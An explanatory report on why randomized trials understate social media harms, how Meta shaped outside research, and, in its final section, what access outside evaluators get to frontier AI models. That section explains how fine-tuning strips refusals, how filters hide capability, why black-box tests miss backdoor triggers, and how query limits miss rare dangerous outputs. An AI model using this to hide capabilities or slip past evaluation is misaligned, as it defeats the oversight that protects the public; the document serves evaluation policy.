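*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) examines the claim that the spread of social media caused much of the decline in US teenagers' mental health since about 2012. Critics of this claim point out that people in trials feel only slightly better after quitting. Felton does not endorse the claim, but he argues that the trials do not test it, because they measure the effects of quitting rather than joining, last weeks rather than years, and change one person's use while everyone else keeps using social media.

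### Three gaps

Suppose a girl joins social media at 14 and gets into the habit of comparing herself with other people. Quitting for three weeks at 16 may not break the habit, so a trial could show little benefit even if joining had done her lasting harm. Similarly, the experiment on X's algorithm found that switching it on changed opinions, but switching it off did not change them back. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) lists this persistence, called hysteresis, among the reasons large experiments may detect nothing even when a platform has effects.

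The typical trial lasts one to three weeks. To learn how two years of use affected a 16-year-old, researchers would ideally compare them with two years of no use. A three-week trial compares two years and three weeks of use with two years of use followed by three weeks without it. The benefit of quitting might grow as old habits fade, or shrink as the novelty wears off, so a short trial can't show whether a longer one would find a larger or smaller benefit.

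Felton considers scale the most important gap. A girl who quits the platforms alone still spends her days with friends who use them. They may show her posts on their phones. If the platforms make them anxious, their anxiety may spread to her. They may also meet in person less often, which leaves her with fewer people to see. The news she reads may be gloomier too, if publishers have learned that negative stories get shared more. But some effects of widespread use could help her, for example if it leads the public to press companies to remove harmful content.

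### Local and global effects

Statisticians call it interference when one person's outcome depends on what happens to other people. With vaccines, for example, each person's risk of infection depends on how many others have been vaccinated.

To define the effects of quitting when there is interference, write Y(own, others) for a person's depression score. Each entry is 1 if researchers encourage quitting and 0 if they do not. Felton distinguishes two averages across the population:

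- The local effect is the average of Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), where researchers encourage one person to quit and nobody else.
- The global effect is the average of Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), where they encourage everyone.

Without interference, the local and global effects are equal. Even with interference, a trial can fairly estimate the local effect if researchers recruit strangers from different schools, because the participants do not affect one another. A person deciding whether to quit needs to know this local effect, but a government considering an age limit needs to know the global one.

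Take an invented product, and suppose that a person's well-being on a 100-point scale is

W = 70 − *a* × (own use) − *b* × (share of peers who use it).

A person's own use is 1 or 0, and *a* is 2 points. The table shows the results when other people's use is harmful (*b* = 6) or helpful (*b* = −3).

| Situation | Well-being if *b* = 6 | Well-being if *b* = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the product | 62 | 71 |
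| One person quits, her peers do not | 64 | 73 |
| Nobody uses it | 70 | 70 |

A trial of individuals compares the top two rows and finds a gain of 2 points (*a*) in both columns. Removing the product for everyone changes well-being by *a* + *b*, which is a gain of 8 points in one column and a loss of 1 in the other. The trial would produce the same data in both cases, and a larger trial would only estimate *a* more precisely.

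Some of a platform's benefits quite plausibly reach people who don't use it. People who left Facebook in the deactivation studies knew less about the news, but they could still hear some of it from friends who had stayed. If everyone had left, they might have known even less.

### When Facebook reached whole campuses

To estimate *a* + *b*, researchers need a change that reaches whole groups. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used the launch of Facebook, which opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread from college to college, and opened to the general public in September 2006. The paper combined Facebook's arrival dates at 775 colleges with about 360,000 responses to a national survey of students' health.

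The study used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook and subtracts the change over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. This removes any fixed differences between the colleges and any trend that affected them all equally. The method gives the right answer only if mental health at the two sets of colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

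The researchers equate the 0.085 SD decline in mental health after Facebook's arrival with a 2-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%. The estimate covers everyone on campus, including the roughly 15% who did not join. It concerns joining rather than quitting, and the harm seemed to grow, at least over the first two and a half years. The study therefore narrows all three gaps, but it covers a text-based website that had no news feed for most of the period.

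But Facebook did not launch at colleges in random order. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that it started with elite universities and reached many community colleges last. Students at the earliest colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the effect the study attributes to Facebook. Leaving out either the earliest or the latest group of colleges makes the result no longer statistically significant, and leaving out the earliest group reduces the estimate to 0.059 SD.

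Braghieri, Levy and Makarin replied to Eckles that leaving out the earliest group could make the estimate too low, since those students had used Facebook longest and may have been more vulnerable. Chance could also easily explain the fall from 0.085 to 0.059. When the researchers allowed each group of colleges its own steady trend, the estimate was 0.077 SD and still significant. The result is good evidence of some harm, but it depends heavily on students at places like Harvard and students at community colleges having followed similar trends before Facebook arrived.

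The study also offers a rough check on the size of *b*. Facebook's arrival on campus raised severe depression by 0.07 SD. In the 2018 deactivation study, which changed one person at a time, the effect on feeling depressed was 0.09 SD. If spillovers did much harm, the campus figure should be clearly larger. Braghieri and colleagues say the similarity is consistent with most of the harm coming from students' own use, but they warn against relying on the comparison because the two studies differ in period, population and method.

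### Using a product because others do

Another study suggests a large *b*, though it measured what people would pay rather than how they felt. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) gave more than 1,000 US college students choices with real money at stake. TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The same users would have paid an average of $24 to have all participating students at their university, themselves included, deactivate together. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $6.

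By this measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off if the product did not exist. The researchers call this a product market trap. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, compares it to a party you would rather attend than miss, but would most like to see cancelled.

In the notation of the invented example, with dollars in place of well-being, TikTok users gain $55 from their own use, so *a* is −55. They would gain $24 if everyone quit, so *a* + *b* is 24 and *b* is 79. Being without TikTok while everyone else has it therefore costs the average user $79 over four weeks. The simple equation ignores that the value of a person's own use depends on how many others use TikTok. Users wanted only $39 to quit if the other participants were also being paid to quit.

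Students who did not use TikTok had even more reason to want it gone. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that including these students raised the average payment from $24 to $43.

The students may have doubted that a campus-wide deactivation would happen, since it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the university. In the Instagram survey, they put the chance at about 45%. But those who thought it more likely placed a lower value on the platform's existence, so doubt probably made the trap look smaller than it is. General hostility to technology doesn't explain the results, because students who did the same exercise with map apps wanted to keep them.

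These amounts are not evidence about mental health. People in the deactivation studies felt slightly better without Facebook, yet they wanted substantial payments to stay off it.

### Are the effects in trials small?

Researchers also disagree about the size of *a*. Haidt and Rausch rely mainly on a review by Burnell and colleagues of 32 trials in which people cut down on social media. After excluding studies they considered problematic, the reviewers found average improvements of 0.19 SD in depression, 0.28 in anxiety and 0.22 in well-being.

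The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average effect of 0.088 SD, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.197. *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, a critique of his review, quotes his conclusion that such effects are "no different from zero". That conclusion is too strong, because the interval includes Burnell's figure for depression as well as zero.

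Haidt and Rausch object that Ferguson mixed very different studies. They cite a reanalysis of his data in which breaks of less than a week made people feel 0.175 SD worse and longer ones made them feel 0.156 SD better. They attribute the early dip to withdrawal. The explanation is plausible, but the reanalysis came after the results were known. In *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*, the statistician Matthew Jané makes a related complaint about subgroup analyses by Haidt's analyst, David Stein. Jané accuses Stein of "questionable research practices" and announces his own continually updated review of the evidence on anxiety and depression.

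The trials in Burnell's review averaged only about 170 participants, and their results may exaggerate the benefit if striking findings were more likely to be published. Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The far larger 2020 deactivation studies found improvements of only 0.06 and 0.04 standard deviations, but they tested adults leaving a single platform, and the comparison group also took a week off.

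Haidt and Rausch argue that even an effect of 0.2 SD matters. They use a well-being scale with an average of 51 and an SD of 7, on which a score below 41 indicates probable depression. If scores follow a bell curve, 7.7% of people fall below that line. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 SD would cut the share by about a third, to 5.0%. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that everyone would benefit equally, including people already close to depression, and that what volunteers gained in a few weeks would last.

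They add that group-level effects "could turn out to be much larger" than those in trials of individuals. That is possible, but a sceptic can fairly reply that the lack of a measurement is not evidence that the spillover is large. Felton's argument means critics can't use small trial effects to refute the claim about teenagers, but it doesn't support the claim. The comparison between the campus study and the 2018 trial is a modest reason to think that *b* is small.

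### Designs that could close the gaps

| Design | Gap it could narrow | Does it need the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whole schools or towns to quit | Scale | No |
| Encouraging whole schools of non-users to stay off | Scale and joining | No |
| Withholding a feature from a random group for years | Duration | Yes |
| Launching a product in different places in random order | All three | Yes |
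| Studying past launches or new age limits | All three, but without random assignment | No, if launch dates and outcome data are available elsewhere |

A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns whole groups to get a treatment or not. If students mainly affect others at their own school, comparing schools where everyone quits with schools where nobody does gives the global effect.

Researchers can also separate *a* from *b* by varying the share of students they ask to quit. For the invented product with *b* = 6, if half the students in a school quit, the quitters score 67 and the others score 65. In a school where nobody quits, everyone scores 62. The 3-point gain among students who kept using the product comes entirely from spillover, which a trial of scattered individuals could not detect.

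Randomizing whole schools instead of individual students makes a trial less precise, because students at the same school tend to resemble one another. If differences between schools account for 2% of the variation in well-being, a trial with 100 schools and 100 students in each is about as precise as one that randomizes 3,400 students individually.

Assigning people to a treatment in groups does not by itself show what happens when everyone receives it. In *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (2021), researchers in Lahore assigned 150 small areas, each 100 metres square, to one of two lessons about misinformation or to none. This limited the chance of people passing the lessons on to neighbours in the comparison group. But they enrolled only five people per area, so they did not test what happens when a whole neighbourhood gets a lesson.

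A recent trial in Indonesia came closer to testing the effects of mass use. Yaputra (2026), in *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health*, reports that researchers divided 1,502 social media users into three groups for a month. One group was asked to quit alone, one was asked to quit along with everyone in their households, and one carried on as usual. Mental health improved in the first two groups compared with the third. Felton cites what appears to be the same trial as suggestive evidence that quitting together helps more. However, only about a third of the other household members complied, and for a teenager, quitting with her household is not the same as quitting with her friends.

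Outsiders can run trials like these without a platform's help, but keeping them going for years is expensive. At the rate paid in the 2020 deactivation study, $150 for six weeks, a year off the platform would cost about $1,300 per person, and many people would drop out. A company can run a long trial cheaply by withholding a new feature or ranking from a random set of users, called a holdback group. To measure spillovers as well, it would have to withhold the change from whole towns or networks of friends.

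A launch in random order would avoid the problem that Eckles found in the Facebook study. Only the company can arrange this, and it has to do so before the product is available everywhere. Afterwards, outsiders have to work with whatever order the company chose.

Governments can also change use on a large scale. Indonesia's new ban on social media accounts covers about 70 million people under 16, according to DW. It relies on the platforms to find and remove the accounts, and 4.8 million were blocked in the first three months, according to Mathai's *Indonesia blocks 4.8 million underage social media accounts*. Because the ban is national, researchers have no comparable group of Indonesian children outside it. If a government introduced such a limit region by region, in random order, researchers would have a comparison group without needing any company's permission.

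Chatbots are now spreading in the same way, and researchers have again begun by randomising individuals. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) recruited 625 people and paid each person in the treatment group $40 a week for two weeks to stop using AI. Such a trial can estimate what a person gains or loses by stopping while others continue. To find out how a school changes when all its students use chatbots, researchers would need to randomise schools while there are still some where few students use them.

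## How did Meta's control limit what the research could show?

Meta's control affected which questions the 2020 researchers could ask, what data they could see and which papers they finished first. There is little sign that it made their published results false. In two other cases, only the company held the evidence. In one, Facebook gave researchers a dataset that accidentally left out about half of its American users. In the other, lawyers suing Meta say the company stopped an internal experiment because it disliked the results.

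### The rules of the partnership

The academics had the final say over how to analyse the data and what the papers said, and an academic was the lead author of every paper. Meta paid for the research, and some of its staff were co-authors. The company could refuse anything that threatened users' privacy or conflicted with its legal obligations.

The academics took no money from Meta. Joshua Tucker told the Bloomberg journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence". They also had their own publicists and refused to discuss the papers with Meta's. At first, Meta employees outside the research team were not supposed to see results until a few weeks before publication. The papers took so long that the team later relaxed this rule. Academics could then present unpublished findings at conferences after a privacy review, and Meta's researchers could share them inside the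 company.

The academics also appointed an independent observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. From June 2020 he sat in on 350 online meetings and two days of in-person meetings, more than 500 hours in all. He conducted 41 interviews with team members and read emails, drafts and the journals' reviews. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he said his task was to judge whether Meta had steered the project towards its own interests and whether others should copy the project.

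Wagner wrote in *Science* that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project was not a model for future collaborations because the academics had "independence by permission". Meta claimed in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

According to Columbia Journalism Review, Wagner and several of the researchers said that Meta provided nearly all the data they asked for and did not try to influence the research. But Wagner also wrote, in a passage quoted by the University of Wisconsin-Madison, that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Both statements can be true, because a company can decide which studies take place without interfering in them.

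### Funding and raw data

Wagner set out several conditions for truly independent research with a company. One is that the company should not be the study's only source of funding. The 2020 project did not meet this condition, though few other funders could have paid for it. At the rates offered, payments to participants in the deactivation study alone would have come to about $2 million.

The 2020 team also never had the raw data on individual users. Academics who work with platforms often become temporary employees, which allows them to see such data, but the team refused to do this because they wanted no financial ties to Meta. They could check the code and watch over a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran it, but they could not load the data onto their own computers and look for problems nobody had thought of.

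The rule that protected the academics from one kind of influence therefore made them more dependent on Meta's staff. Rules for outside evaluators of AI models also have to address this trade-off. Meta had a legitimate reason to restrict the data, which recorded the private behaviour of millions of people.

Working unpaid also limited who could take part. Wagner points out that researchers in many countries could not afford to go without pay and still hire their own assistants and publicists. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that the two academic leaders could choose their colleagues only from people who had already worked with Meta through Social Science One, an earlier data-sharing programme. Recruiting people who knew the data saved time, but it meant that no one on the team was new to the company.

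### What Meta's researchers did not volunteer

Wagner also thinks outside researchers must be able to learn from people inside the company how the platform works. The 2020 project partly met this condition, because the academics learned a great deal about how Meta collects, stores and organises its data. However, former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer more.

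The leaders of one study asked Meta for data on which users were connected to each other, but Meta refused to provide it for individuals. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have the network data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used some. When the academic objected that Meta had said no, the researcher explained that another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data.

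Wagner could not tell whether Meta's staff had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other. He saw Meta's researchers readily offer advice on methods, and he saw possible signs of withholding only when it came to data access. Information is more clearly missing about Meta's emergency changes to the algorithm, because the company refused to give details.

### Which questions came first, and which Meta ruled out

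Wagner's remaining condition is that outside researchers should be able to guide the order of the work. Meta's researchers told Wagner that the experiments on the platforms were probably the least likely to show large effects, and recommended finishing those first. The academics agreed. Three of the first four papers reported feed experiments, and The Atlantic ran the headline "So maybe Facebook didn't ruin politics". A year later, only one more of the 17 planned papers had appeared.

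The team had good reasons to publish the experiments first. They were the easiest to analyse, and leading journals like studies that can establish cause. Wagner thinks most people would have published the quickest papers first. But the team could have started with a broad description of the information circulating on Facebook. That paper needed much more work, and its lead author was an assistant professor who needed it published to get tenure. The order probably affected the public's first impression more than the scientific record, because other papers followed.

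Another restriction had a more lasting effect. Meta let the academics remove parts of the feed or switch people to a chronological one, but it did not let them invent new features. Some of them had wanted to design changes that might reduce polarization or help people believe true things. The innocent explanation is that there was too little time. The project began in spring 2020, and the team had to design the studies, register them and get ethical approval before the autumn. Building new features would also have taken engineers away from other work.

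Even so, the restriction excluded the experiments that could best have shown how to improve the platform. Stray and colleagues, and Piccardi and colleagues, later ran experiments of this kind, using browser extensions to test their own rankings.

The academics also wanted to analyse what people wrote in their posts, to detect hateful language and coordinated fake accounts, but Meta was reluctant to let them. Wagner attributes this reluctance partly to privacy and partly to public relations.

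A later project has a similar limit. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a collaboration with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, in which Meta gives four laboratories data on teenagers' use of Instagram but not on the specific content they saw. Meta's own researchers have studied such content and found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Those figures don't show that the content caused the problems. Teenagers' feeds are sensitive data, but without data on what teenagers saw, the four laboratories cannot investigate whether it did.

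### The quarrel over Nick Clegg's summary

When the first papers came out, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that they supported earlier research. According to Clegg, there was little reason to think that the main features of Facebook and Instagram "alone" made people harmfully polarized, or that they had "meaningful effects" on people's political views and actions.

Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers, but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly. The journal *Science* objected to Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner said the journal was right.

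The word "alone" makes the claim about polarization hard to dispute but not very informative. As Wagner says, American polarization is much older than social media, and no serious researcher thinks social media is its only cause. The claim about meaningful effects is more substantial, but the experiments support it only for particular changes lasting a few months, and only if "meaningful" means large. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the economists behind the deactivation study, said it "cannot say one way or the other" whether social media has caused polarization over a decade. Hendrix and Barrett (2024) quote him in *The Politics of Social Media Research*, an essay accusing Meta of spinning the results.

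Hendrix and Barrett also argue that leaked company documents are "far more compelling" than the experiments. The documents include an internal finding that Facebook failed to stop the "Stop the Steal" movement from using the platform to undermine the 2020 election. This finding is serious evidence about how the movement organised and how the company responded, neither of which the experiments studied. But it doesn't measure whether using Facebook changed the average person's politics, so it cannot replace the experiments.

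Meta also said it had no plans to allow another round of election research in 2024, and in August 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that outsiders used to track public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The 2020 project had taken years of Meta researchers' time, so the company had reason not to repeat it even if it did not fear the results. Whatever Meta's reasons, outside researchers could not repeat the experiments on their own.

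### Half of Facebook's American users were missing

Social Science One, announced after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, gave academics a very large dataset on the links people shared. For every link with at least 100 public shares since January 2017, the dataset recorded how many users had viewed, clicked or shared it, broken down by traits such as age, country and political leaning.

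In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the American figures were wrong. They covered only people who had engaged with political pages enough for Facebook to estimate their politics, according to the New York Times report excerpted in the Social Science Research Council's *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). That left out roughly half of Facebook's U.S. users. The company said the data for other countries did not appear to be inaccurate. The missing users were those without identified political preferences, although Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe them as users with such preferences.

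Feinberg reports that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the error by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had made public. According to Engadget, those figures came from a transparency report the company released in August. By then researchers had been using the data for about two years. Megan Squire, a computer scientist at Elon University, joined a call on which Facebook apologised to 47 people. She said all their projects were at risk and some were "completely destroyed".

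The data error had a modest effect on at least one study. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with the corrected figures. The estimated share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%, because the users missing from the original data clicked on fake news less. The error had therefore made Facebook look worse than it was, which is evidence against deliberate deception.

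The corrected figure was still nearly three times the 2.5% that the team found in a representative sample of users. The remaining gap comes from the dataset's threshold of 100 public shares. People share fake stories publicly more often than other links, so a dataset limited to widely shared links contains too many of them. Facebook had disclosed this threshold, so outsiders could measure the distortion it caused, but they could not measure the distortion from the missing users until Giglietto had other figures to compare.

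The academics in the 2020 partnership worked closely with the people who prepared their data, which would have helped them catch mistakes. But they, too, would have struggled to find an error in raw data they could not open.

### Project Mercury

In November 2025, lawyers for US school districts suing Meta and other platforms filed a brief quoting internal documents about a Meta study called Project Mercury. The project began in 2019, and in 2020 Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to test what happened when people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) reports that, according to the documents, people who stopped using Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less.

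According to the brief, Meta then stopped further work and told its staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. One employee insisted that the study did show a "causal impact on social comparison", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Another worried that keeping quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cigarettes.

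Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the study was a pilot, meant to test whether researchers could remove "expectation effects". People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who believe it is bad for them may report feeling better because of that belief alone. Stone said the pilot failed to solve this problem, so Meta did not continue. Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025) quotes him as saying the study found only that "people who believed using Facebook was bad for them felt better" without it.

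Expectation effects are a real problem for every deactivation study, but failing to rule them out does not show that they caused the whole improvement. Meta could have published the pilot with a warning about this weakness. In Meta's favour, it let academics ask similar questions about mood in the published 2020 deactivation study, which a company determined to bury the subject would probably not have done. That study neither confirms nor refutes Mercury's result, because both of its groups stayed off the platform for the first week.

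The brief also accuses Meta of lying to Congress when it said it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The quoted finding is about people who stopped using Facebook, not teenage girls specifically, so it does not by itself prove the statement false.

When the brief appeared, the underlying documents were not public and Meta had asked the court to strike them, so outsiders had to judge the study from quotations that Meta's opponents had selected. Other court cases have since exposed more disputes about Meta's internal research. In August 2026, in a federal trial in Oakland over claims by 29 states, a lawyer for Colorado accused Meta of "scrubbing" information from its internal documents (MLex, 2026). The accusation came during an argument over how much Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, could tell the jury. Sattizahn (2025) had told the US Senate that Meta shut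 down work to detect harm and assigned his team to build features to increase engagement instead.

On 25 August, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Meta had wrongly withheld parts of a 2023 staff chat as legal advice when they contained business advice, according to another MLex report (2026). The next day, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, Ortutay and Chan (2026) report. The settlement ended the trial without a verdict, so it did not resolve why Meta stopped Mercury. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that the school districts' cases continue.

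Meta says the settlement will establish an independent foundation for social media research, according to IAPP. An independent auditor will also check whether the required protections for teenagers work. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Tech Policy Press that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

### False results or selected questions?

A company that controls which experiments researchers can run can mislead the public without falsifying anything. Suppose it could test ten changes to its feed. Four would each reduce polarization by 0.05 SD, and six would have no effect. If it lets researchers test only those six, they will accurately report six null results. Readers may conclude that the feed has no effect on polarization, although the ten changes would reduce it by an average of 0.02 SD.

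Pre-registration does not prevent this, since researchers can register only the studies they are able to do. In *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*, Heiss and Freiling (2026) make the same point and add that working with a company can influence researchers without their noticing, because people tend to return favours.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also suspect bias in the choice of statistical tests. In one study of Facebook's benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance. The 2020 partnership applied a much stricter test to possible harms. This difference matters when comparing published benefits with published harms. But the 2020 team had good reason to be strict because it tested dozens of outcomes, and the academics had the final say over the analysis.

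Independent studies provide a rough check on whether Meta's involvement made the results false. Where researchers without Meta's help asked a similar question, they mostly got a similar answer:

| Change tested | Outcome | With Meta | Without Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic to chronological feed | Affective polarization | No detectable effect | No detectable effect (on X) |
| Leaving Facebook | Affective polarization | Down 0.03 SD | Down 0.06 SD |
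| Leaving Facebook | Mood or well-being | Up 0.06 SD | Up 0.09 SD |
| Leaving Facebook | News knowledge | Down 0.10 SD | Down 0.19 SD |
| Chronological to algorithmic feed | Political attitudes | Not tested | 0.12 SD more conservative (on X) |
| New rankings designed by researchers | Affective polarization | Not tested | Small reductions |

Leaving Facebook had smaller effects in the study with Meta than in the 2018 study, but they went in the same direction. The exception is issue polarization, which fell detectably only in the 2018 study. The two studies differed in enough other ways to explain this without any interference by Meta.

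The evidence therefore points more to a biased choice of questions than to false results. It does not show that Meta chose the questions to get null results, because time, cost and privacy could explain most of those choices. The comparison also covers only published research, so it cannot show how many other studies Meta stopped or never began.

Heiss and Freiling want systematic reviews that compare studies done with and without companies. One such review, of sugary drinks, found that most industry-sponsored studies reported no effect on weight or diabetes, while nearly all the independent ones found harm. Social media research has too few matched pairs of studies for a comparison that firm, partly because many of the experiments can be run only by the companies.

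## What access do outside evaluators of frontier AI get?

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, often invite outsiders to test a new model before its release. These evaluators can usually prompt the model for a few days to three weeks. Some can read the model's written reasoning or test versions of it without safeguards, but no company is known to have given them full access to a closed model's internal workings. The company chooses who takes part and usually reviews what they publish, as in Meta's partnership with academics.

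### Who the evaluators are

METR, a non-profit, tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own, especially AI research. Apollo Research looks for deception, such as a model hiding what it is doing from its developer. Governments also have testing bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Specialist firms focus on single risks. SecureBio, for example, tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

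In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared eight companies' use of outside testers. OpenAI had nine outside groups test GPT-5, though one was a team from Microsoft, its largest investor. Google DeepMind used outside testers but did not name them. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, worked with an academy that belongs to a government ministry. The comparison lists no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

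Academics and others can test the public product without anyone's permission, and they test what users actually get. But the product's safeguards may hide what the model can do, and by the time these testers find a dangerous capability, the public already has it. Testers with access before release can report a problem while the company can still fix it.

### Access to the model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: model access, information about the model, and time. It grades model access by how much of the model's internals the evaluator can reach.

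With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers. The company may also go beyond what the public product offers by turning off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, supplying a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse, or showing the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. These options help evaluators tell whether a model can't do something or won't. But evaluators can't try every prompt, so the result depends on which ones they think of. Black-box testing is particularly poor at finding backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain trigger, because the evaluator would have to guess the trigger.

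Grey-box access lets evaluators work with some of a model's internals. They may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word, or activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. They may also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples. If safety training makes a model refuse questions about pathogens, a little fine-tuning can undo the refusals and reveal how well the model can answer.

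White-box access lets evaluators inspect and alter any part of the model. They can change its activations while it is running and see how its behaviour changes. They can also compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the model would alter the output, and use them to search systematically for harmful behaviour instead of guessing at prompts.

Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, where a model has a dangerous capability and the test misses it. More time and information also reduce false positives, because evaluators can rerun a test that gave a surprising result and check whether a fault in the test caused it.

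### How a test misses a capability

Safeguards can hide a model's capability even when the evaluator's tasks are good. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the filters on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026. When the filters flag a request about hacking or biology, Fable 5 can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

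In a hypothetical example, the strong model completes 60% of hacking tasks and the weaker one 20%, whichever tasks they get. If the filters send 50 of 100 tasks to the weaker model, it completes 10 and the strong model completes 30, so the product scores 40. An evaluator who regards 50 as the danger level would conclude that the product is safe, but someone who got around the filters would have a model that scores 60. Fable 5 tells users when the weaker model is answering, so a careful evaluator would know that 40 was too low, but could not get the strong model's score without the company's help.

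Limits on the number of queries can also keep evaluators from seeing rare failures. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for an attack once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can make only 300 attempts has a 74% chance of seeing none (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), while an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed. As with the null results on polarization, what a negative result rules out depends on the size of the test. No successes in 300 attempts is good evidence against a success rate above 1%, but not against one of 0.1%.

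If a dangerous answer is short and known in advance, an evaluator with access to log-probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to give it by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, without waiting for the answer to appear. This method is much less useful for long tasks that a model could complete in many ways.

Short deadlines limit how hard evaluators can try to bring out a model's abilities, and users then have months to discover what the evaluators missed. A model may fail a task at first and succeed once someone has written better prompts or software that lets it use tools and correct its mistakes. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

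### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts of access into levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box, with reasoning visible, filters that can be turned off, and helpful-only versions | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities | White-box |
| Information | The developer's standing instructions to the model, sensitive topics in the training data, how the safeguards work, and statements about internal test results | Detailed methods of internal tests and settings of the deployed system | Full internal test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data |
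| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Very large gains, or releases that depend on the results |

The 20-day figure comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes that period as appropriate for most evaluations. The paper describes AL1 as leaving too little time to design tailored tests, yet it sets the same minimum for AL2, which is inconsistent. The two levels actually differ in what evaluators can see and do.

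The levels also help show where current practice falls short. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They relied on public reports, so companies may have given more access than they found. xAI, for instance, told the Future of Life Institute that it had allowed outside testers more than five weeks, but did not name the testers.

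### Days and weeks

Some companies and evaluators publish how long a test lasted. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected these figures with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. The table combines some of these figures with two more recent cases from METR (2026) and Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

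| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
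| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | AISI | None |

All of these tests lasted less than 20 business days. Many companies disclose no figures, so the table may not represent the industry, but it includes several of the most capable models of their time.

The AI Security Institute estimated in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. Tests that use methods tailored to the model take one to two weeks, and the deepest tests, in which experts try at length to get dangerous help from the model, can take several weeks. By these estimates, three working days on Opus 4.6 allowed for automated tests and little more.

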